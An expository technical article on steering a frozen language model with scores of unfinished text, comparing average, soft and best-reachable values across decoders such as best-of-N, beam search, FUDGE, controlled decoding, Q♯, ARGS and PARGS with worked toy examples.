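# When scores of unfinished text can validly steer a language model toward aligned completions

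## Steering a language model by scoring unfinished text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding method picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens at each step. An unfinished response is called a prefix, and any finished response that begins with it is one of its completions.

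Developers who want better responses can retrain the model, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights so that its responses score higher under a model of human preferences. They can also leave the weights unchanged and influence which tokens the model chooses as it writes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that retraining costs more than many users can afford. A small scoring model, however, is cheap to train and can guide any base model, the frozen model that proposes the text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the term prefix scorer for a function that assigns a number to an unfinished response, which a decoding method uses to choose what to write next.

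A decoding method has to choose the first sentence of a response long before the response can be graded, because the reward, the number that measures quality, is given only to finished responses. The reward may come from a program that checks an answer, or from a reward model, which developers fit to pairs of responses so that the one people preferred gets the higher number. In the setting of Mudgal and colleagues, every unfinished text gets a reward of zero, and the response is scored only when it reaches the end marker.

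### Best-of-N and the two openings

Best-of-N avoids the difficulty of scoring unfinished text by scoring only complete responses. The base model generates N full responses independently, a reward model or checker scores each one, and the highest-scoring response goes to the user.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe all possible responses as a tree, with the prompt at the root, prefixes at the branching points and finished responses at the leaves. Best-of-N uses its compute on the leaves, while prefix scoring uses it closer to the root, where one decision can cut off or open up a whole branch.

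In a very small example tree, the base model begins with opening A or opening B, each with probability 1/2. Responses that begin with A earn a reward of 1.0 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Responses that begin with B earn 0.4 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average reward is 0.1 after A and 0.3 after B, so an unsteered response earns 0.2 on average.

The best response, the good ending of A, has probability 0.05, so best-of-N needs 14 responses for a better-than-even chance of finding it and 45 for a 90% chance. But the average reward of best-of-N rises quickly, to 0.32 with two responses and about 0.46 with four, which is more than the highest reward possible with B.

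### Four ways to use a prefix score

Greedy choice is the simplest decoding method. The base model proposes several candidates for the next piece of text, which can be a single token or a longer block. The scorer rates each resulting prefix, and the decoding method keeps only the highest-scoring one. Mudgal and colleagues draw K blocks of a fixed length, keep the best-scoring one, and continue from there. A user can start reading once the first block is chosen, whereas best-of-N must finish every draft first.

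Suppose the scorer in the two-opening example rates B's first sentence above A's. Greedy choice keeps B, and the best reward it can then reach is 0.4, because the response worth 1.0 starts with A. This can happen even if the scorer makes no error. If its scores are the average rewards, 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, they correctly forecast how the base model would do on average from each opening, and B still wins. In a long text, the same choice comes up at every sentence. Myopic drift is the repeated choice of pieces that score well now but lead to a worse finished text.

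Reweighted sampling multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by a factor that grows with the candidate's score, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws a candidate at random from the result. In logarithms, the multiplication adds a multiple of the prefix score to each next token's log-probability. A scorer that favours opening B makes opening A less likely but still possible. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), methods for steering a frozen model differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score. The score might estimate the average reward of the completions, the highest reward still reachable, or something between the two.

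Beam search holds several prefixes at once. At each step it extends all of them, scores the extensions, and keeps the top few. The number it keeps is the width of the beam. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, describe the version common in mathematical reasoning, where the scorer is a process reward model (PRM), trained to rate the steps of an argument. In their formulation, the search divides a total of N candidates per step among the prefixes in the beam. With a width of one, the search is greedy. If every prefix gets exactly one extension, the search prunes nothing until the end and becomes best-of-N. A beam of width two would keep opening A in the small example, though real texts have many more than two openings.

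Best-first search can return to unfinished texts it set aside earlier. It keeps them in a queue ordered by score, takes out the highest-scoring one, extends it, scores the result, and puts it back in the queue. The pseudocode in *LLM-First Search* (2025) repeats these steps until the token budget runs out. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) traces the approach in language models to GPT-f, a theorem-proving system that kept a priority queue of goals still to prove. A later system, Q\*, ranks partial reasoning by the reward collected so far plus an estimate of the reward to come.

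With the average rewards as scores, best-first search also starts with B. It finds the ending worth 0.4, which moves to the head of the queue. A search that stops at the first finished response returns that ending. If the search has budget left, it can still go back and extend A, which remains in the queue. Greedy choice and beam search cannot return to a prefix they have dropped.

Widening the beam doesn't always solve this problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer version of the example with two openings. With the length set to twenty, each response is a string of twenty zeros and ones, and the base model picks each digit with equal chance. The reward is 1 if the first digit and the last ten are all zero, 1/512 if the first digit is one, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore 1/1024 after an opening zero and 1/512 after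 an opening one. Even with a width of 512, beam search using these exact averages has discarded every string that starts with zero by the time it reaches the tenth digit, so it ends up with a reward of 1/512.

A sampler that treats the same scores as odds does far better than beam search. It starts with the digit zero one time in three, and then always earns the full reward of 1, because every wrong digit in the second half has a score of zero. The scores are perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the decoding method uses them. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better on other problems, so neither method is better in general.

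### The target distribution

Reweighted sampling needs a definition of success other than "the highest reward", since it is meant to produce a spread of responses. The usual definition starts from a trade-off. Reward should be high, but the steered text should stay close to what the base model would have written. Mudgal and colleagues give the reason: too much drift is likely to damage the model's other abilities. The standard objective is

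average reward − β × KL(steered model, base model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the steered model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the steered probability to the base probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The KL weight β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

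One distribution maximizes this objective exactly. Write p(y | x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The target distribution is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a bonus that grows exponentially with reward. When β is very large the bonus is nearly the same for all responses and the base model returns. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Papers differ in notation, and some use β or λ for the inverse of this quantity.

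For the two openings, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Response | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1.0 | 5% | 21% | 55% | 99% |
| B, reward 0.4 | 25% | 32% | 25% | 1% |
| B, reward 0.2 | 25% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |
| A, reward 0 | 45% | 26% | 9% | under 1% |

At β = 0.25, the target distribution begins with A 64% of the time, although A is the worse opening on average. It also gives the worthless ending a 9% chance, because it stays close to a base model that often writes that ending.

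The target has a simple formula but is hard to sample from, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. One way around this is to use a prefix scorer. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, with the right kind of score, reweighting one piece at a time reproduces the target exactly. They also show that a steered model's shortfall on the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the target, so doing well on the objective and sampling close to the target are the same task.

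Best-of-N has no β, but N similarly limits how far it can move from the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound of about 0.64 for four responses and 5.9 for a thousand.

### What "valid" can mean

A prefix score can be good for one purpose and useless for another, so anyone who claims that it steers validly has to name the purpose. Three purposes are common.

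One is maximization, where the method should return the completion with the highest reward. In the two-opening example, that completion is the good ending of A. Theorem proving is a natural case, since one correct proof is enough.

Another goal is sampling, which means producing responses with the frequencies of the target distribution. At β = 0.25, a method that always returned the good ending of A would fail this test but pass the maximization test. In their survey of decoding methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) treat maximizing a score and sampling from a target as separate goals. Rohatgi and colleagues prefer sampling, partly because they see evidence that it is more robust when the scorer is imperfect.

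The last standard is that the method should beat best-of-N, which samples independent drafts, when both use the same amount of compute. A scorer that meets this standard might be worth having even if it neither finds the maximum nor matches the target. There is good reason to hope for this. Suppose that a correct response takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 1/2. Only about one full draft in a million is then correct. With a perfect scorer that rejects each wrong step as it appears, the model needs about two tries per step, or about forty generated steps in all.

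Proofs of such savings depend on conditions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that ranks prefixes by the base model's own estimated probability and applies the reward only to finished responses. If the base model gives each correct token probability 1/C, there are cases where plain beam search with C²/16 samples per prefix (625 for C = 100) loses the best response at least half the time, because rare tokens that happen to be sampled displace the correct one. Filtering out such tokens reduces the samples needed per prefix to roughly C. The samples needed then grow only polynomially with the length of the response, whereas the guarantees for best-of-N can require exponential growth.

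The result assumes, however, that every prefix of the best response is clearly more probable than any rival prefix of the same length. The two openings break that assumption at once, since A and B are equally likely and A's good ending is rare. This seems to me​ — 

a demanding condition, because steering matters most where the base model seldom writes the best response unaided.

Experimental results are mixed. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates by choosing among candidates block by block. Joo and Klabjan, drawing on several earlier studies, report that search guided by off-the-shelf process reward models often does worse than best-of-N. Such comparisons mean little without a stated budget, and Hariri and colleagues want separate reporting of quantities that share no common unit, such as generated tokens and calls to a scorer. A method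 that generates half as much text but scores every sentence may use no less computation overall.

### Two gaps

In practice, the reward and the prefix score are both approximations, though the discussion so far has taken the reward as given and the score as a sound guide to it. Welleck and colleagues distinguish what the user would find acceptable, the reward that approximates it, and the learned score that approximates the reward. Steering can go wrong if either approximation is inaccurate.

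A prefix score may not match the final reward because the scorer has to predict that reward from only the beginning of a text. A scorer built for finished responses may not help, since Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on full responses can assign arbitrary values to partial ones. Myopic drift also arises between prefix score and final reward, because a score that accurately predicts the average final reward can still be the wrong one to maximize.

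Predicting the final reward more accurately does not fix a mismatch between that reward and what people want. If the reward model gives 1.0 to a confident falsehood, a perfect prefix scorer leads the base model to that falsehood more reliably than a poor one would. All three meanings of "valid" are defined in terms of reward, so a method can satisfy any of them and still produce a response that nobody wanted.

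## What the score of an unfinished text should estimate

In the two-opening example, greedy choice picked opening B even though the scorer forecast average reward exactly, so better training would not have helped. A developer therefore has to decide which quantity a scorer should estimate before asking how accurate it is. The literature on steering uses at least three such quantities and often calls them all "value functions".

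### Three values for the same prefix

Let s be a prefix together with its prompt. Let p(y | s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from s, writes the finished response y, and let r(y) be the reward of that response. The average value is the mean reward of the base model's completions:

average(s) = Σ p(y | s) · r(y), summed over all completions y of s.

The best reachable value is the highest reward among the completions that the base model could write at all:

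best(s) = max r(y), over all y with p(y | s) > 0.

The soft value also depends on β, the price of departing from the base model:

soft(s) = β · log Σ p(y | s) · exp(r(y)/β).

The exponential gives high-reward completions extra weight in the mean, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. The soft value rises to the best reachable value as β approaches zero and falls towards the average value as β grows. When β is large, the soft value is roughly the average value plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β. If two prefixes have the same average value, the one whose completions vary more in reward therefore has the higher soft value.

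After opening A, the reward is 1.0 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the mean of exp(reward/β) is 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,203.5. Multiplying its logarithm, 7.70, by β gives a soft value of 0.770. After opening B, the reward is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.2, so the mean is about 31.0 and the soft value is 0.343.

| Value | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.100 | 0.300 |
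| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.159 | 0.305 |
| Soft value, β = 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.310 |
| Soft value, β = 0.25 | 0.462 | 0.319 |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.343 |
| Best reachable value | 1.000 | 0.400 |

Opening A ranks above the other opening only when β is below about 0.38. Above that, A's good ending is so rare that writing it would require too large a departure from the base model.

The three values agree when all completions of a prefix earn the same reward, and they differ more as the completions become more varied. In ordinary prose, nearly every prefix has nearly the same best reachable value, because a language model gives some probability to almost any string. Even after a bad first step, it could write that the step was wrong and go on to a perfect answer. The best reachable value therefore gives a decoder little basis for choosing between prefixes.

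### Why the soft value reproduces the target distribution

The target distribution gives each response y the probability q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. A decoder that writes one token at a time needs the target's next-token probabilities, which can be derived from this definition.

Let W(s) be the mean of exp(reward/β) over the base model's completions of s, which is the sum inside the logarithm of the soft value. Now add up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with s. The base probability of each one is p(s), the probability of writing s, times p(y | s). Taking p(s) and Z out of the sum leaves

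q(s) = p(s) · W(s) / Z.

Append a token v to s. The probability that the target continues s with v is q(sv) divided by q(s). Z cancels, and the result is

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · W(sv) / W(s).

The denominator W(s) equals the sum of p(v | s) · W(sv) over all possible next tokens, so the ordinary rescaling step already divides by it. A decoder that multiplies each next-token probability by W(sv) and rescales therefore samples from the target distribution exactly, without computing Z.

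At β = 0.1, the two openings have weights of 2,203.5 and 31.0 and equal base probabilities, so the decoder starts with A 98.6% of the time. After A, it chooses the good ending with probability 0.9996. Multiplying the two gives 99%, which is the probability of that response under the target.

The same steps show that the logarithms of the ratios of steered to base probability, summed over every token in a response y, equal r(y)/β − log Z. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves this identity and warns that an arbitrary scorer need not satisfy it. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same reweighting for any generator that works through a chain of intermediate states, such as a language model or a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step.

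The derivation depends on taking the mean of an exponential. A common shortcut instead uses the exponential of the mean, exp(average value/β), as the weight. The table shows how often each rule starts with A.

| β | Target distribution | Weight exp(average value/β) | Weight exp(best reachable value/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 45.0% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.9% | 40.1% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 63.9% | 31.0% | 91.7% |
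| 0.1 | 98.6% | 11.9% | 99.8% |

At β = 1 the shortcut is nearly harmless. As β falls and the developer asks for more reward, the target moves towards A while the shortcut moves away from A. The best reachable value has the opposite error, because it ignores how unlikely the base model is to write the good ending.

In this example, with β = 0.1, a decoder that takes the shortcut of using average values has a mean reward of 0.45 at a KL divergence of 0.89 from the base model. The target distribution for the same β has a mean reward of 0.99, but its divergence is much larger, at 2.89. A fairer comparison is with the target for β = 0.275, which has a mean reward of 0.62 at a divergence of 0.87. The average-value decoder's reward is more than a quarter lower than that, at about the same divergence.

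### FUDGE and the chance of a good ending

The practice of training a scorer on prefixes and multiplying it into the next-token probabilities owes much to Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. They wanted a frozen model to write text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities they needed:

P(next token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(next token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix and next token).

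The base model supplies the first factor. For the second, Yang and Klein trained a small classifier to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. They labeled each complete text by whether it had the attribute, then gave the same label to every prefix of that text. At each step their decoder scores the base model's 200 most probable next tokens.

This is the exact rule from the derivation, with exp(r/β) replaced by a weight of 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for the rest. The mean of these weights is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Average value is therefore the right quantity for this goal, provided that the decoder multiplies by it directly rather than putting it in an exponent.

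In the main experiment, the model had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, it had to write a second that rhymed, scanned as iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained one classifier for each requirement on text from the base model, GPT2-Medium, and added the classifiers' log-probabilities, assuming the requirements were roughly independent. The steered model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time, but Yang and Klein advise against taking this comparison seriously.

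One completion shows why the classifier has to predict the ending. The line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, the model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A scorer that checked only whether the text so far rhymed would not have scored "pretty" higher than "clear".

Yang and Klein also note that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant could strengthen the steering. They decline to do so because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. A larger constant makes the attribute more likely, but the decoder then samples from a distribution that nobody has specified.

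### Controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues extended the approach from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward. Their method, controlled decoding, starts from an objective for a single choice of token. With the notation converted to β, the decoder at prefix s should maximize

mean of average(sv) over its choice of v − average(s) − β × KL(steered next-token probabilities, base next-token probabilities).

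The first two terms measure how much the choice raises the expected reward if the base model writes everything afterwards. The last term penalizes departing from the base model at this one token. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the unique solution makes the steered probability of v proportional to p(v | s) · exp(average(sv)/β). This is the shortcut in the table above, which is therefore exactly right for this tokenwise objective.

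"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the scorer in two ways. In the first, CD-FUDGE, the base model writes a full response, and the scorer learns to predict its reward from every prefix. Each reward is a noisy label, but the labels for a given prefix average out to its expected reward. In the second, CD-Q, the scorer learns to match the average of its own predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only finished responses supply a real reward. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write, though it still needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

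When the decoder uses the same scorer to choose whole blocks, its output follows neither the tokenwise solution nor the target distribution. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the method by the strong empirical results of best-of-N.

The controlled decoding (CD) experiments used a small model, PaLM 2-XXS, as both base model and scorer. With response length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-N with fifty. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, probably because its predictions were noisier.

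For helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, they used a larger model to judge how often a steered response beat one from the base model, and plotted this win rate against KL divergence. Tokenwise sampling improved little on the baselines. Both blockwise methods improved on them substantially, but neither matched best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. In summarization, blockwise CD-Q beat a retraining method called identity preference optimization (IPO) but fell short of best-of-N.

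The KL figures for the blockwise methods are upper bounds. Each block adds at most the best-of-N bound for the same number of candidates, so a 128-token response written in 32-token blocks with four candidates each is assigned a divergence of about 2.5, even if the true value is lower. The blockwise methods may therefore have performed better at a given divergence than the plots show.

The advantage of longer blocks is not clear evidence against average value. A longer block does leave less of the text to forecast, but the scorers were also weak, and noise alone could explain why comparing single tokens achieved so little. On held-out pairs of dialogue responses, the scorers picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

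### One token at a time and the whole response

Mudgal and colleagues describe their tokenwise objective as more restrictive than the full-response objective, which the target distribution maximizes. The KL penalty is not the reason, because token-by-token penalties add up to the full-response penalty. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) sets out the chain rule behind this: the KL divergence between two models' full responses equals the sum of their next-token divergences, averaged over prefixes written by the first model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states the same equivalence for step-by-step penalties when later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

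The two objectives differ in what they assume about the rest of the text. The tokenwise objective values a token as if steering stopped immediately afterwards. Under the full-response objective, the steered model also writes the rest, which raises its reward and adds to its KL cost. The soft value includes both effects:

soft(s) = mean reward of the target's completions of s − β × KL(target's completions of s, base model's completions of s).

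After opening A at β = 0.1, the target almost always takes the good ending. Its mean reward is 0.9996 and its further KL divergence is 2.30, which gives 0.9996 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.770, as before. The average value of 0.1 describes a continuation that the steered model would almost never write.

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to criticize controlled decoding. Their counterexample is a tree with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the right gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, a decoder that uses average values always takes the left branch and earns 0.1, while the target takes the right one and earns 1.

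They also argue that controlled decoding is further from the base model than the target is when the base model rarely goes left. Their formula for the target's divergence counts only the choice of branch, but reaching an ending with probability 0.05 adds log 20, or about 3.0. The claim therefore holds only if the base model goes right more than twenty times as often as left. If it takes both branches equally often, controlled decoding is closer to the base model but earns less reward.

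Their own method, also called Q♯, learns the distribution of rewards that the base model's completions earn from each prefix and computes the soft value from it, so one trained scorer works for any β. Zhou and colleagues compared it with controlled decoding (CD) on the math problem sets GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), using a one-billion-parameter scorer to steer eight-billion-parameter models.

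| Problems and base model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: CD | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: CD | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gains in accuracy are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points, and the type of value may not account for all of them. In separate tests of Q♯, replacing squared error with a loss suited to reward distributions added one or two points, and a second round of data collection added about one more point. But KL divergence from the base model was two to three times as large with controlled decoding, which also had slightly lower accuracy.

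When an answer is either right or wrong, the average value is the chance c of a right answer, and the exact weight is W = 1 + c · (e^(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, the setting used for Q♯, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, so W is almost proportional to c unless c is tiny. Doubling the chance of success therefore roughly doubles the weight, much as in FUDGE. Controlled decoding instead uses exp(c/β), which grows 12-fold when c rises from 0.25 to 0.5 but only 1.01-fold when c rises from 0.001 to 0.002. It therefore strongly favors the better of two prefixes that are both likely to succeed, but barely favors the better of two that will probably fail. For right-or-wrong rewards, switching to the exact weight needs no new training, because it can be computed from the same estimate of c.

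The shortcut can also be harmless. In another test, a model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, and it tended to pick the first branch at random and follow it to the end. Every completion of a given first step then earns the same reward, so the three values are equal. Controlled decoding and Q♯ both corrected this tendency and reached nearly perfect accuracy.

### An exact value in the wrong decoder

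Greedy choice and beam search use a score only to rank prefixes, which changes what the score should estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search with exact best reachable values finds a response with the highest reward, even at a width of one. This works because at every step at least one next token leaves the best reachable value unchanged, and greedy choice picks such a token.

Exact average values offer a weaker guarantee. The average value of a prefix is the mean of the average values one token later, so at least one next token has a value as high as the current one. A greedy decoder that compares all possible tokens therefore never lowers the value, and the finished response has at least the base model's average value. In the two-opening example, the greedy decoder gets 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the unsteered model. Nothing better than the base model's average is guaranteed,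 as the failure of beam search in the twenty-digit example showed.

Beam search can fail even with exact soft values, which take account of rare good endings, as a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows. The strings again have twenty random digits. The reward is 1 if the first digit and the last ten are all zero, 1/2 if the first digit is one, and 0 otherwise. With β at about 0.080, every prefix within the first ten digits has a soft value of about 0.44 if it starts with zero and exactly 0.5 if it starts with one. By the tenth digit, 512 prefixes start with one, so a beam of width 512 keeps only those and ends with a reward of 1/2.

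A sampler that uses the same soft values as weights starts with zero a third of the time, and when it does, it almost always earns the full reward. Its mean reward is about 0.67. Beam search earns less than this sampler here, even though people use beam search to maximize reward.

Lowering β below about 0.072 would fix this case, because the soft value of a first zero would then exceed 0.5 and greedy choice would get the full reward. But that threshold shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the string, so no single β is low enough for texts of every length. To get the highest reward from a greedy decoder, a developer needs the best reachable value, or the soft value at a β low enough to rank prefixes the same way. Sampling from the target distribution instead requires the soft value at the intended β, used as a weight.

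### Who writes the rest of the text

Average value is the mean score of the completions the base model would write after the prefix. Once a decoder steers every token, the base model isn't writing the rest unaided, so this average is no longer an accurate forecast. Several groups have therefore averaged over completions from something other than the unaided base model.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object in *Transfer Q* that controlled decoding uses the base model's value in place of the optimal one. They define the optimal value as the highest expected reward that any writer could obtain from the prefix, which for text is the best reachable value. Nobody can compute this directly, so they estimate it by averaging the rewards of completions from a model already aligned by retraining. They report up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. However, their decoder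 also starts from the aligned model's next-token probabilities, so some of the gain may come from a better starting point rather than a better estimate of value.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, retrain the scorer on the output of the model it steers. They train a first scorer on the base model's responses, use it to guide the generation of new responses, and train a second scorer on those. The second round raised the mean reward from 2.8 to 3.1 in a dialogue task, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 in summarization.

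Fresh averages of this kind better reflect what the steered model will write, but they omit the KL penalty for writing it. Suppose a scorer learned the exact mean reward of the target's own completions at β = 0.25, which is 0.86 after A and 0.34 after B. Using these means in the exponent as before makes the decoder start with A 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the target and 31% with the base model's averages. Neither set of averages makes the decoder sample from the target, though the new one might suit a developer who cares little about staying close to the base model.

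The field has not settled on one definition. *COLLAB* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) states the tokenwise objective with an optimal value, which it notes is unavailable in practice. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the base model's average. Papers that share the formula exp(value/β) can therefore describe quite different decoders.

For the full-response objective, the soft value of a prefix is the value of continuing as the target would, but its formula averages only over the base model's completions. Zhou and colleagues stress that this holds because appending a token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. A developer can therefore learn the soft value from the base model's unsteered text, so the apparent circularity of needing the target's own completions doesn't arise.

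Steering still changes which prefixes need scoring, and a scorer trained only on the base model's prefixes may be unreliable on the unusual ones that steering produces. In the training procedure for Q♯, the steered model therefore writes up to a random point, and the base model then finishes the response. Each round of training adds prefixes closer to those the decoder will reach, while the quantity the scorer has to learn stays the same.

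## Why a judge of finished text can misjudge unfinished text

The average value, the soft value and the best reachable value describe how the completions of a prefix turn out, so a scorer needs training signal about prefixes to learn any of them. Many developers already have a reward model trained only on finished responses. The easiest way to steer is to score unfinished text with that model and use the scores directly.

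### How a reward model learns from pairs

For each pair of finished responses that people have compared, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other response's.

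The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two finished responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to that prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the reward has no natural zero. The network can also score a prefix, since a prefix is a string of tokens like any other, but no term in the loss depends on that score.

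### What the loss leaves open

Rashid and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a reward model minimizing this loss on finished responses may assign any value to a prefix. They define a token's reward as the change in score when the decoder appends it, so the score of a text is the sum of its token rewards. Training determines only the sum for a finished response. With 100 tokens, that is one equation in 100 unknowns, so the score after each of the first 99 tokens can be anything.

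In the extreme case, every prefix scores zero and the last token carries the whole reward. A decoder that adds r/β to each candidate's log-probability then adds nothing to any token that continues the text, so it chooses among those tokens as the base model would. The decision to stop also becomes arbitrary, because only the end marker receives the finished response's score. Adding a large constant to the scores of all finished responses would leave the loss unchanged but make the decoder stop early.

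The scores could also be misleading. In the two-opening example, a reward model could score all four finished responses perfectly but give opening A −5 and opening B 5. Its loss would be as low as that of a model with sensible prefix scores.

The theorem shows which scores the loss permits, but not which of them training produces. Its proof treats each text's score as a separate unknown, whereas a neural network computes all its scores with the same weights. Half a summary looks much like a short summary, so the network will probably score the two similarly. It may give the half summary a lower score for breaking off, but a decoder compares prefixes of equal length, so much of that penalty would cancel. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how bad the scores are in practice.

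### Two early decoders

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied a full-response reward model directly to prefixes. At each step, the decoder appends each of the base model's most probable next tokens, usually ten, to the text. It scores each candidate by adding w times the reward model's score for the resulting text to the base model's score for the token, where w corresponds to 1/β. It then picks the highest-scoring candidate or samples from the candidates.

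The ARGS experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model. The reward model matched human preferences on about 75% of held-out pairs of finished responses. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over unguided greedy decoding, though a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero, and the same reward model both steered the text and measured the gain. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. It rated ARGS better or tied 64% of the time against unguided greedy decoding, and 54% of the time against ordinary sampling from the 40 most probable tokens.

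As token selection gave more weight, w, to the reward model's prefix scores, the average reward of the finished responses rose up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favors short-term rewards. The same reward model scored the prefixes and the finished responses, so disagreement between the model and people cannot explain the fall.

Arbitrary prefix scores could cause that pattern, but accurate ones can too. When a decoder samples with exact average values in the two-opening example, the mean reward rises from 0.20 without steering to 0.50 at β = 0.25, then falls to 0.40 as β approaches zero. The fall in the ARGS experiment is evidence of myopic drift, but it doesn't establish the cause. ARGS remains a common point of comparison, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it as the token-level baseline.

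A slightly older method, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), trained its scorer on prefixes. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on texts with a label between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating. Their loss is the squared difference between the label and the model's prediction after every token, with more weight on later tokens. The prediction that minimizes this loss for a given prefix is the average label of the training texts that begin with that prefix. This is an average value over the training texts, not over the base model's completions. Theorem 1 does not apply to this method, because its loss has a term for every prefix, although Rashid and colleagues list it beside ARGS as an example of learning from full responses only.

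In the main test, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, with prompts taken from web text. Without steering, 25.7% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. With strong steering (β = 0.01), this fell to 0.5%, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger language model, rose only from 11.3 to 13.7. The toxicity ratings came from an outside service, the Perspective API, rather than from the scorer used for steering. But toxicity is a favorable case for prefix scoring, because one abusive word usually determines the rating of a 20-token text, whatever follows it. The quality of a summary or an argument may depend on its last sentence.

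### Giving each prefix its response's label

To fix ARGS, Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss but apply it to prefixes of every length. For example, if people preferred one response to another, the first ten tokens of the preferred response count as preferred to the first ten tokens of the other. They call the resulting decoder PARGS, for partial alignment as reward-guided sampling.

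Their Lemma 2 shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ(r(s₁) − r(s₂)) equals the probability, under the preference data, that a response beginning with s₁ beats one beginning with s₂. If one prefix scores two points higher than another, responses beginning with it would win 88% of such comparisons.

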